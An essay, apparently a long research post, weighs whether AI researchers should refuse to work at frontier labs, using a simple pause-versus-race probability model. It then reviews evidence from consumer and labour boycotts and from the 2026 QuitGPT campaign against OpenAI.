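But a company that says it must build AI because others would do it worse takes on a further duty. Nate Soares, a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), writing as So8res. He isn't sure whether building superintelligence on those grounds can be moral, but he is sure that anyone who does it must do everything they can to change the circumstances that force the choice on them. Alexander could accept this, because he wants people to work for Plan A too. A fair test of whether a company means what it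 says is whether it pushes as hard for a pause as it does for its lead.

### Pausing without giving up

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a better version, in which a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It would move the affected staff to alignment or product work instead of firing them. If its rivals didn't follow, it would start training again.

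A pause like this limits the damage to Plan C. The company gives up some of its lead, but it keeps its researchers, computing power and income, and it gets more alignment work done in the meantime. If a rival pauses too, both have more time. In the model, x could be almost as large as for a company that shuts down for good, while y would be much smaller.

Alexander prefers companies to agree in advance that each will pause if the others do, which looks safer because no company has to go first. Irving replies that such an agreement isn't necessarily easier to achieve than a pause by one company. A company that made the promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, which companies tend not to do. A company pausing alone can define the pause around its own teams and projects, and improve the definition later as others join.

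One weakness of Irving's plan is that rivals have a reason to wait if they know the company will resume when they ignore it. The company also has to decide how long to give them, and its investors will want a short deadline. But even if the attempt failed, we would learn something about whether rivals are willing to slow down. That would be useful to know before relying on Plan C, which also requires companies to pause together.

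Anthropic took a more modest step on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), no specific incident prompted the decision. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is part of what Irving recommends. But Anthropic's other capabilities research continues, and it didn't make the length of the delay depend on whether anyone followed.

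Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because a company can lose valuable time on one large training run while its researchers keep finding better methods. The delay would then hurt the company a lot commercially without slowing AI much. The security and alignment work that Anthropic does during the six weeks may be worth more than the two or three days. Lifland thinks more highly of another measure Anthropic is trying, a 14-day wait before it uses a much more capable new model to help build the next one. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress.

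It is too early to know whether rivals will match any of this. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had echoed the calls for guardrails, which is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Karpf (2026), who studies politics and the internet, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had already responded favourably to Amodei's first essay in September. Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race, and that the industry shouldn't police itself. A leader does gain if everyone slows down together, since it stays in front. But it also has the most to lose by slowing down alone, so Anthropic's delay is better evidence of sincerity than its essays.

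### What about China?

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he accepts that a company should sometimes stop unilaterally, but disagrees with SURA's supporters about whether that time has come.

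The worry about authoritarian states is reasonable if whoever builds a superintelligence can control it, because a government could then use it to dominate everyone else. If nobody can control it, it will be about equally deadly whether people in San Francisco or Hangzhou build it, and winning the race is worth nothing. So the more someone doubts that anyone will solve alignment in time, the less weight they should give to the argument about China.

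The argument also applies much more to countries than to individuals. If the US government banned frontier development for two years and China carried on, Chinese companies could close a gap of 6–12 months and take the lead. That would leave the US less able to slow down later, when AI might be more dangerous and researchers might have better ideas about how to use the time. One engineer who leaves Anthropic has almost no effect on the gap between the two countries, so she can consistently quit and still think that a unilateral American ban would be a disaster.

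Lifland recommends that the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. The AI Futures Project calls this fallback Plan B. Alexander puts it under Plan C, which obscures that a country can try a pause first and still race later.

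Such a pause would use up some of the American lead, and China might keep talking while its companies caught up. In his dialogue, Alexander also raises the possibility that China would sign an agreement and secretly break it. The two governments have shown some signs that they can cooperate on AI. In September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But a hotline requires far less of either side than a pause, so the agreement is only weak evidence about p.

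The US can also slow China without racing. Amodei wants the US to keep its export controls while it negotiates, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If export controls keep the lead from shrinking during a slowdown, refusing to race has a smaller downside than the argument from China suggests.

### Who are the careful ones?

Plan C requires someone to decide which companies deserve to win, so Buterin's objection to "we are the good guys" reasoning applies to it. He also borrows a distinction that Alexander himself made in the 2010s between symmetric weapons, which work equally well for good and bad people, and asymmetric weapons, which work better for good people. Violence is symmetric, while logical debate is asymmetric, at least when people do it well, because it is easier to argue for something true. Buterin thinks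 Plan C goes against this idea, since any company can race and tell itself that it will be careful later.

People who follow Alexander's reasoning in good faith could together produce the race they all fear. Staff at Anthropic might race because they trust OpenAI less, staff at OpenAI might race because they trust xAI less, and a Chinese engineer might join an AI company because he doesn't want the US to have superintelligence to itself.

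Alexander answered that he also favours bargains in which everyone gains. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most alignment-pilled companies. If the bargaining fails, he doesn't think the next step should be pressing the better side to surrender. In the reply that Pace quotes, he compares SURA to asking good citizens to stop voting for the Democrats, whom he supports as the lesser of two evils, or to asking a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also thinks Twitter is terrible, but he won't ask honest people to leave, because bad people would then dominate the public debate.

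Pace offers analogies in which the better side is itself a threat. One is the militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the cartels can. In another, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and well-meaning people build a rival that is just as deadly, promising to fix it once everyone has joined. In a third, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than a competitor's and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay there or quit and condemn both companies.

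These comparisons show where the two men differ, though none of them settles the matter. An election always has a winner, so a vote that the Democrats lose helps the Republicans. But companies don't have to build superintelligence by a fixed date, and if one drops out, the others may take longer to get there. Nuclear weapons can deter an enemy for decades without being used, while a superintelligence that its makers can't control is dangerous as soon as they switch it on. Alexander's analogies work well if the careful company would probably build something safe, and Pace's work better if it probably wouldn't.

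Buterin is right that sincerity is no evidence of being careful, but some companies may still be more dangerous than others. Outsiders can compare what companies do, and more access would improve the comparison. Amodei has committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and wants governments to require this of its rivals. If those evaluators can publish what they find without the company's approval, people will be better able to decide which company to support, if any.

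### Which beliefs matter most

People disagree widely about these quantities, so the table shows which ones change the answer. It starts with the example's numbers (A = 0.9, C = 0.5, p = 0.1, x = 0.05) and changes one at a time. The last two columns show how much refusing could damage Plan C before doing more harm than good.

| Belief | Largest acceptable fall in C | As a share of C |
| --- | --- | --- |
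| Original numbers | 2.4 points | 5% |
| Plan C will probably fail (C = 0.1) | 4.7 points | 47% |
| Plan C will probably work (C = 0.8) | 0.6 points | 0.7% |
| A pause is fairly likely anyway (p = 0.5) | 4.4 points | 9% |
| Refusals barely help to bring about a pause (x = 0.01) | 0.4 points | 0.9% |
| Refusals make a pause less likely (x = −0.01) | None | None |

The biggest disagreement is about C. Someone who gives Plan C a 10% chance should accept losing up to nearly half of that chance to make a pause five percentage points more likely, while someone who gives it an 80% chance should accept losing less than a hundredth of that chance for the same gain. This explains why people who think alignment is nearly hopeless tend to find SURA obvious, and why arguments about loyalty or courage rarely persuade people who think alignment is going fairly well.

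Alexander thinks SURA may hurt even the campaign for a pause, while Mowshowitz thinks people who quit and raise the alarm obviously help. The record of past resignations is the best evidence on this.

By contrast, the initial probability of a pause, p, matters little. If p falls from 10% to 1%, the largest acceptable damage to Plan C falls from 2.4 points to 2.1. So the claim that a pause probably won't happen is a weak argument against refusing, unless it also means that refusals can't make one more likely.

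The model also assumes that a pause leads to a better outcome than a race. wolajacy (2026) disagrees in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that a pause would end the investment boom that drives AI, that progress would be hard to restart, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. On this view A is lower than C, so making a pause more likely does harm. But investors might well come back once there was a safe way to build something so profitable, and a ten-year delay is very different from never building superintelligence.

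The example describes a whole movement, since no single person could raise the chance of a global pause by five points. For one person, x and y are both tiny, and only their ratio matters. Refusing helps if y/x is less than (A − C)/(1 − p), which is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, with the original numbers. A researcher can therefore decide without knowing how large her effect would be, if she can judge whether the damage to Plan C from her leaving would be less than about 0.44 times what it would add to the chance of a pause.

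How she leaves therefore matters. A safety researcher who quietly quits Anthropic to work in an unrelated field weakens Plan C and does nothing for Plan A, so by this reasoning she should have stayed. A capabilities researcher who quits Anthropic and publicly explains why does more for Plan A, and her leaving mainly slows Plan C a little. Since the careful companies' lead may be only weeks, and racing to keep it makes their rivals hurry too, Alexander's argument gives her little reason to stay.

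## What do boycotts in other industries show?

Most research on boycotts is about consumer businesses, such as fast food, beer and cars. It shows how often these companies give in and why, but it isn't direct evidence of what would make a frontier AI company give in.

### How often do companies give in?

Brayden King, who studies social movements and business at Northwestern University, did the best-known research on how companies respond to boycotts. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examines why some companies conceded and others didn't, using boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of 133 boycotts that King drew from the same years, about 25% won a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). In an earlier count by Monroe Friedman, cited in *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo,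 Hart and Zingales, 2022), 24 of 90 American boycotts from 1970 to 1980, or about 27%, at least partly achieved their aim.

The concessions often cost companies little. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes a 2001 boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced plans to raise its spending with minority businesses by 35%.

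Other companies respond with publicity. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television shows it considered indecent, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) found that this kind of response is common, with companies issuing an average of 3.4 press releases about their good deeds in the six months after a boycott began, up from 2.4 in the six months before. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott. An AI company could do the same by announcing a grant for safety research without changing the disputed policy.

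### Publicity and lost sales

King found in 2008 that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of press coverage. Coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined. He concluded that boycotts work mostly by threatening a company's reputation.

The typical boycott has little effect on sales, King says in *Do Boycotts Work?*, published by Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. Shoppers buy out of habit, and even people who denounce a company may keep buying from it. Many boycotters were never customers. If animal rights activists boycott KFC, it loses few sales because most of them weren't eating there anyway. Some organisers know this. An environmental group that boycotted Heinz over the dolphins killed in catching its tuna wanted to damage the image of a brand marketed as healthy and caring, and didn't expect to hurt the company's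 revenue.

In a 2011 study, King found that share prices fell when boycotts were announced. Over the day of the announcement and the day after, the average company lost just under half a percent relative to what the movement of the whole market would predict, or about $460 million for a company worth $100 billion. Large companies lost more, while companies with plenty of spare cash or a high place in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies lost less. When a boycott received a new day of coverage, the fall was about 0.6 percentage points larger for each earlier article about it. These figures reflect investors' fears, which may differ from what the boycotts actually cost the companies.

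The average boycott target got only 0.6 follow-up articles in five national newspapers over six months, and none got more than six. Boycotts led by large organisations got about ten times as much follow-up coverage as those led by informal groups, and a celebrity's support roughly quadrupled it. So a boycott's success may depend more on who runs it than on how many people join.

### The boycotts nobody reported

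King's 25% is the success rate for boycotts reported in at least one national newspaper. Many others were never reported, and McDonnell and King think their targets probably didn't respond. If there were three unreported boycotts for every reported one, and none of the unreported ones succeeded, the true success rate would be about 6%. Nobody knows the real ratio. The number of reported boycotts also depends on which newspapers researchers search. McDonnell and King searched six instead of five and found 195 boycotts in the same years. The count also leaves out some cases that would raise the rate, such as companies that give in quietly after a private threat.

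The missing boycotts probably don't undermine the link between coverage and success. If boycotts with no coverage nearly always fail, adding them would strengthen the link. But the link doesn't prove that coverage causes companies to concede. Journalists may write more about boycotts that already look likely to succeed, and famous companies both attract journalists and have more to lose.

The data are also old, ending in 2005, before most people used social media. Boycotts have since become much more common. UT Austin's *The emerging downside of consumer boycotts* (2017) reports that the six largest US newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007, and argues that the later surge is probably overwhelming the public. King had the same worry in 2017 and suggested that companies might do better to wait for news coverage to fade. If managers have learned to do that, the success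 rate for reported boycotts may now be well below 25%.

### Goya, Bud Light and Tesla

Some newer studies measure sales directly, and they show that a boycott can raise sales, lower them or do almost nothing.

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin food brand, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott and Trump's supporters organised a buycott. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) used household purchase records to examine the effect on sales. Although the boycott dominated social media and news coverage, sales temporarily rose by 22%, according to INFORMS's *Political controversy triggered by Goya CEO’s Political Statements in 2020 Sheds Light*, and by 56% in heavily Republican counties.

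The increase disappeared within three weeks because the new Republican customers didn't come back. SciTechDaily reports that a modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks in heavily Democratic counties. But Latinos, who are Goya's core customers and tend to vote Democratic, didn't significantly cut their purchases.

Bud Light had the opposite experience in 2023, when conservatives boycotted it over a social media promotion with a transgender influencer. Shortform's *How Boycotts Work (Or Do They?)* notes that Bud Light's sales and the share price of its parent company, Anheuser-Busch, both fell, with sales falling sharply. Within months, Bud Light was no longer America's best-selling beer, and its sales were still well down a year later.

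Tesla may have lost far more. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) used monthly vehicle registrations in US counties to study how sales diverged between Democratic and Republican areas as Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, became more involved in right-wing politics. They estimate that without his politics, Tesla would have sold 67–83% more vehicles between October 2022 and April 2025, or 1 to 1.26 million more. They estimate that monthly sales would have been about 150% higher by the first quarter of 2025.

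Industry analysts doubted the estimate, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). It implies that Tesla would have sold about a million vehicles a year in the US, when its best year was about 671,000. One of the researchers, Kenneth Gillingham, replied that Tesla could have produced the extra vehicles. Comparing counties could also overstate Musk's effect if rival electric cars would have won over more buyers in Democratic areas anyway. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but a large loss is plausible, especially as Gillingham and colleagues also find that Musk's politics raised other carmakers' sales of electric and hybrid vehicles by 17–22%.

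These losses didn't clearly change Musk's behaviour. He left his government post in May 2025, but his temporary appointment was about to end.

Three differences between the cases probably help to explain the results.

| | Goya | Bud Light | Tesla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How easy is it to switch? | Harder for people who cook with it every week | Very easy, with similar beers on the same shelf | Easy for someone already choosing a new car |
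| Do other people see the purchase? | Rarely | Often, in bars and at parties | Yes, every time the owner drives |
| Did regular customers share the grievance? | Perhaps, but most kept buying | Many did | Many did |

Three cases are too few to show which difference matters most, but visibility seems important. Friends can tease someone for ordering a Bud Light, but they won't know which brand of beans that person has at home. ChatGPT is easy to stop using, but people mostly use it in private, so a boycott of it has to spread without much social pressure.

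Sales studies of the same boycott can disagree, so it is risky to rely on any single one. One group of economists found that the 2003 boycott of French wine, over France's opposition to the Iraq war, cut sales by 26%, while another found no such effect.

### Why other people buy more

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales built a mathematical model to compare boycotts with voting by shareholders. In their model, many small companies sell the same product. Each can stay "dirty" and do harm h to the world, or become "clean" at cost d. Cleaning up is worthwhile for society if h is greater than d. The harm is spread so thinly that no one has a selfish reason to prevent it, but some people also care about others. A boycott then works like this:

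1. A fraction v of customers refuse to buy from dirty companies.
2. Demand for dirty products falls, so their price falls.
3. Customers who don't care about the harm take advantage of the lower price and buy more.
4. Clean products become more expensive, so the boycotters buy less.
5. Companies switch until the price difference is exactly d, when clean and dirty companies make the same profit.

The share of companies that become clean is:

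Clean share = v − k × v × (1 − v)

Here k is larger when cleaning up costs more and when a small price cut makes other people buy a lot more. If k is above 1, a small boycott doesn't lead any companies to clean up.

Suppose 100 customers each buy one unit, 100 companies each sell one, cleaning up costs $10 a unit, and k is 0.5. If 20 customers boycott the dirty product, its price falls by $2, and the clean product costs $8 more than the original price. The boycotters cut their purchases by 40%, to 12 units, while the other 80 customers buy 10% more, or 88 units. A boycott by 20% of customers therefore leads only 12% of companies to clean up.

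The same thing happens when workers refuse jobs and dirty companies raise pay to replace them. Broccardo and colleagues expect a labour boycott to work better than a consumer boycott where highly qualified workers are scarce, because raising pay then attracts few replacements.

Each boycotter in the example also pays $8 more per unit for a benefit that goes almost entirely to other people. In the model, nobody will do this unless at least some people care a lot about strangers. To estimate how much, Broccardo and colleagues use the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million on incinerating a toxic chemical instead of putting it in the Ohio River. The pollution did about $350 million of harm. If every company faced that choice, nobody would boycott unless some people valued a dollar of benefit to strangers at more than about four cents. A shareholder vote in the same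 example needs almost no altruism.

In this model, a boycott can even do harm, because the people who join may care enough to force a change that costs more than the damage it prevents.

### When a vote works better

Broccardo and colleagues calculate that someone with $500,000 spread across the US stock market would have lost 19 cents if DuPont had built the incinerator, and that society would have gained $331 million after subtracting its cost. Even a shareholder who cares only slightly about other people would have reason to vote for that. If most shareholders vote for it, all of them share the cost, including those who voted against it, as with a tax.

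A shareholder vote can fail when one shareholder has a very large stake. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so in a hypothetical calculation the incinerator would have cost them $3.8 million, and they would have needed to care much more about strangers to want it. There is no evidence that the family had any part in the decision. Voting is also useless if most shareholders don't care at all, or if one person controls the company. The economists' example of such control is Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI.

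The model leaves out publicity, which King found to be the main benefit of boycotts. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the media will cover a shareholder vote twice at most but can cover a boycott every time someone famous joins it. So a small, committed group may achieve more with a boycott, whether or not its cause is good.

### A market with few sellers and scarce staff

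The model assumes many small companies, none of which can affect prices. Only a few companies sell frontier AI, and this changes the result in several ways.

When customers leave ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't automatically cut its price, so other people have no new reason to subscribe. OpenAI loses business, mostly to a few rivals, as Tesla did when its customers bought other electric cars. That should make a boycott of one AI company more effective than the model predicts, at least if the company doesn't respond with discounts or give the spare computing power to someone else. But switching only helps if a rival already does what the boycotters want, and people who object to all frontier AI have no such rival to switch to.

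Scarce staff could have even more power. Broccardo and colleagues consider a labour market with only one employer, which must choose between cleaning up and hiring from a smaller pool of workers. If enough workers refuse to work for it, it cleans up, and they lose nothing. Suppose cancelling a surveillance contract would cost an AI company $50 million, and losing 20 senior researchers would cost it $200 million. If all 20 credibly threaten to leave, the company should cancel the contract, and they can keep their jobs. If only two threaten to leave, and losing them would cost $20 million, it should keep the contract.

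AI researchers can threaten to leave a company more easily because they have several possible employers and can find another job quickly. But having several employers also makes the whole industry harder to change, since a company that ignores the researchers' grievance can hire people who don't share it. The threat to leave is also weaker if every rival has a similar contract and the company knows the researchers have nowhere better to go.

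Another assumption is that every company can become clean and stay in business. That is reasonable when the demand is to drop one contract or stop funding a political campaign, but much less so when it is to stop building frontier models, which could cost the company most of its value.

Boycotters also need to convince a company that they will keep their word. Once companies have paid to clean up, customers are tempted to go back to the cheaper dirty product, and a company that expects this won't clean up. Something similar could happen if people who left an AI company for moral reasons returned as soon as it released the best model. Large customers can make more believable promises. In June 2020 Unilever announced that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter in the US for the rest of the year, and anyone could check whether it did.

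### Which AI companies would be easiest to move?

King's results suggest targeting a large, well-known company that has recently damaged its reputation and doesn't have much spare cash. OpenAI is the best-known AI company, and its individual subscribers can move to a rival within minutes. Anthropic has plenty of cash and relies more on business customers. Those customers may not share the public's grievances, and they have often built their own software around Anthropic's models.

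Anthropic's reputation for safety gives it more to lose. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) found that companies that present themselves as responsible are more likely to become targets, partly because people notice when they fall short. In King's 2011 study, the most admired companies got 4.4 times as much follow-up coverage as unranked ones, and King advised such companies to concede early. A campaign that caught Anthropic breaking one of its own safety promises would probably worry it more than losing a few thousand subscribers. The same campaign against xAI would probably achieve less, because few people expect xAI to be careful and Musk has shown he can put up with angry customers.

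A boycott could also make politicians distance themselves from the company. *Blacklisted Businesses* found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the targeted companies' donations, and the companies received fewer invitations to congressional hearings and fewer government contracts. This could matter a lot to companies that want to influence AI regulation, but it would matter less under an administration that dislikes the boycotters more than the company.

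A boycott's demands probably matter as much as its target. Most of the companies in King's data could have met the demands without giving up their main business, yet only about a quarter of the boycotts won anything. A campaign to make an AI company publish its safety tests or end one military contract might have similar odds if it gets enough media coverage. The odds would probably be much worse for a campaign to make the company stop developing frontier AI.

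## What did the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT achieve?

QuitGPT had several things that King's research suggests a boycott needs: a famous target, heavy news coverage, and demands that OpenAI could meet without giving up its main business. By October 2026, two publicly known changes had partly met those demands. The boycott probably cost OpenAI very little money, and the company's employees seem to deserve more credit than the boycott for at least one of the changes.

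### From a donation to a Pentagon contract

The campaign began in January 2026, after filings showed that Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had given $25 million to MAGA Inc. The Decoder reports that the Brockmans and two other donors supplied more than half of the $102 million the fund raised in the second half of 2025. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Brockman's largest previous political donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. He says he gives to shape AI policy, not to support a party. The organisers also objected that ICE was screening job applicants' résumés with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model.

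At first the campaign mainly wanted to hurt OpenAI. QuitGPT wrote on its website that ChatGPT's lead was "fragile", that people could push OpenAI "over the edge", and that making an example of the company would warn other chief executives against working closely with Trump.

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who became one of the campaign's driving forces, made a more general case for choosing a single target. In a *Guardian* article quoted in Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, he wrote that the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023 succeeded because they were "narrow and easy", with a clear target and good alternatives. ChatGPT fits that description, but two successes don't prove the rule. The Goya boycott also had one target and plenty of rival brands, but Goya's sales rose. Even an easy boycott can be slow to work. The Nestlé boycott took seven years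 to win an agreement.

QuitGPT grew much faster after 27 February, when Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon over limits on military use broke down. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to deploy its own models in the Pentagon's classified network (Euronews, 2026). Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on 3 March.

The organisers later set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in technology. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums. They also want OpenAI to bar anyone from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They say they will end the boycott only once OpenAI has verifiably done all this. Setting conditions for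 ending the boycott is a better strategy than trying to destroy the company, because OpenAI has no reason to change if its critics will attack it whatever it does.

### What the organisers counted

In February, 17,000 people had signed pledges saying they had cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions or would do so, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. By mid-February the campaign claimed 700,000 supporters, Futurism reported. The claim rose to 2.5 million in early March and eventually to 4.5 million.

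The larger figures and the first one measure different things. According to a footnote on QuitGPT's website, its total included anyone who had shared the campaign on social media or joined on the site. Fox 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) describes the 2.5 million in a similar way. Someone who had never used ChatGPT could therefore add to the total by reposting a link. In June, QuitGPT claimed four million "actions" on its site. Caswell found that this figure came from signatures, share counts and app data, so it may have counted some people more than once.

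The organisers told Psst.org that they had directly caused more than 200,000 subscription cancellations, which is about 4% of 4.5 million. Psst.org hasn't verified this. Even if the claim is right, 200,000 is about as many subscribers as OpenAI normally loses in five days. Alberto puts the number of individual subscribers at about 35 million, and if 41% leave within a year, as PitchBook estimates, about 39,000 leave on an average day.

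The organisers also say they cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock market, so nobody could have observed such a fall. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year, so the organisers presumably multiplied the lost revenue by about 31 to reflect how highly investors valued the company.

### What the app data showed

News reports about people deleting ChatGPT mostly relied on estimates from one market research firm, Sensor Tower. The firm's own account, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), reports that US uninstalls rose 295% from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February, to about four times Friday's level. We can't tell from this percentage how many people deleted the app. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their usual level, so the extra uninstalls over those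 four days equalled about eight normal days' worth. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription. The organisers say that uninstalls rose by "almost 600%", about twice Sensor Tower's figure, but don't give a source.

Other figures look less dramatic in context. US downloads of ChatGPT rose 14% on the Friday and fell 13% on the Saturday, which left them about 1% below Thursday's level. They fell another 5% on Sunday. The app's daily US users also fell 13% on Saturday, but were only 2% lower than the previous week. Some of the fall was probably due to the weekend, since many people use ChatGPT for work.

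Claude's gains are easier to see. Its US downloads roughly doubled over the Friday and Saturday, and it reached first place in Apple's US App Store, up from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But its downloads rose 37% on the Friday, before most people could have heard about OpenAI's deal, so some of the new users were probably rewarding Anthropic for its refusal or had just learned from the news that Claude existed.

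ChatGPT also remained far larger. Lee says its mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. On Monday 2 March, daily users worldwide rose 10% for Claude and 3% for ChatGPT. Given the difference in size, ChatGPT gained roughly 18 times as many users that day.

### Did OpenAI lose customers for long?

Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, and nobody seems to have published data on how many users who left came back. That matters a lot because Goya's new customers had disappeared within three weeks.

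Market share can't show what the boycott achieved, because ChatGPT's share was already falling. Alberto reports that it fell from 69.1% of the US mobile market for AI apps in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, before the boycott could have had much effect. Over the same period, Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and xAI's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. A better test would compare cancellations in Democratic and Republican counties before and after February, as Gillingham and colleagues did for Tesla's sales.

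The possible loss of revenue was small. Alberto imagines that 10 million people quit and that 5% of them had been paying $20 a month. OpenAI would then lose $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, which is 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it aimed to earn in 2026. (Alberto says 0.33%, which is slightly too low.) Boycotters may be more likely than the average user to have a subscription. But even if all 4.5 million people QuitGPT claimed as participants had cancelled a $20 subscription, the loss would be $1.08 billion a year, or 3.6% of the target.

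Large customers could make more difference than individual subscribers. One supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract that the organisers say is worth over $1 million a year, about as much as 4,200 individual subscriptions.

Alberto also considers what it would take to end ChatGPT's dominance, using a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues. They had groups of 20 people settle on a shared convention and then added people who pushed for a different one. The original convention held until these people made up 25% of the group, when everyone switched. A quarter of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be 225 million people. The comparison is weak, as Alberto partly acknowledges, because people in the experiment needed to match each other, while friends can easily use different chatbots. A company may also give in to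 a boycott long before it loses a quarter of its customers.

### What OpenAI changed

The first change came within days of the Pentagon deal, when Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and said OpenAI would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. As written, the amendment meets much of QuitGPT's demand about surveillance, but it doesn't address the demand about autonomous weapons. OpenAI also kept the contract, and outsiders can't easily check what happens on a classified network.

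The second change involved Brockman's donations to Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigns against AI regulation. The group had said that the Brockmans would give it $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group represented its views and that it had never donated to a super PAC. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) explains that the public only found out on 30 September, when *The New York Times* reported it.

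This is only a partial concession. Brockman could still donate later, and he has made no known promise to stop giving to Trump. The $25 million donation to MAGA Inc. that started the boycott had already gone through.

### Customers, staff or politics?

It's hard to tell from the timing what influenced the contract, because uninstalls, protests, bad press and employees' objections all came at about the same time. Altman responded quickly, which makes it plausible that customers had some influence. But the organisers themselves say he admitted his mistake at a staff meeting, which suggests he was also worried about his employees.

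For Brockman's donation, the evidence points more clearly to pressure from staff. In May, employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about the super PAC at a tense meeting, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, also credits the staff. Brockman told employees he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". The staff had their own grievance, because they saw his donation as an attempt to block AI regulation, while QuitGPT began with his support for Trump.

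Some of what employees did cannot explain Brockman's decision to stop, because it came later. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports stricter safety rules. They did so in July, after Brockman had told staff he was stopping.

The timing fits the staff explanation less well. In February Leading the Future expected the second $25 million by the end of March, but it never came, so Brockman was already late before the meeting in May. The boycott was at its height in those weeks and may have made him hesitate. He may also have had doubts about the group, since he said in a May interview that he didn't agree with all its spending. Or employees may have complained to him earlier. Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside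 OpenAI, but it has an interest in presenting its rival's loss as a popular victory.

Politics probably mattered as well. Curi's sources say that executives adapted as the political backlash against AI grew. By late October, Leading the Future was losing other donors too, according to Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026). Those losses came too late to influence Brockman, but they suggest that supporting the group had become unattractive to donors QuitGPT wasn't targeting.

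OpenAI has made a larger change that QuitGPT didn't ask for, and there is little reason to credit the boycott with it. In September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would push for mandatory national safety rules. Employees told Curi that they had helped bring about this shift towards regulation, while OpenAI said its policies mainly followed from how fast its technology was advancing.

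I suspect the boycott helped mostly by making OpenAI's politics more embarrassing for the people who work there. The organisers hoped for something like this. They told Psst.org that workers have "immense power to change policy from within" and that the campaign could give them a basis for using it.

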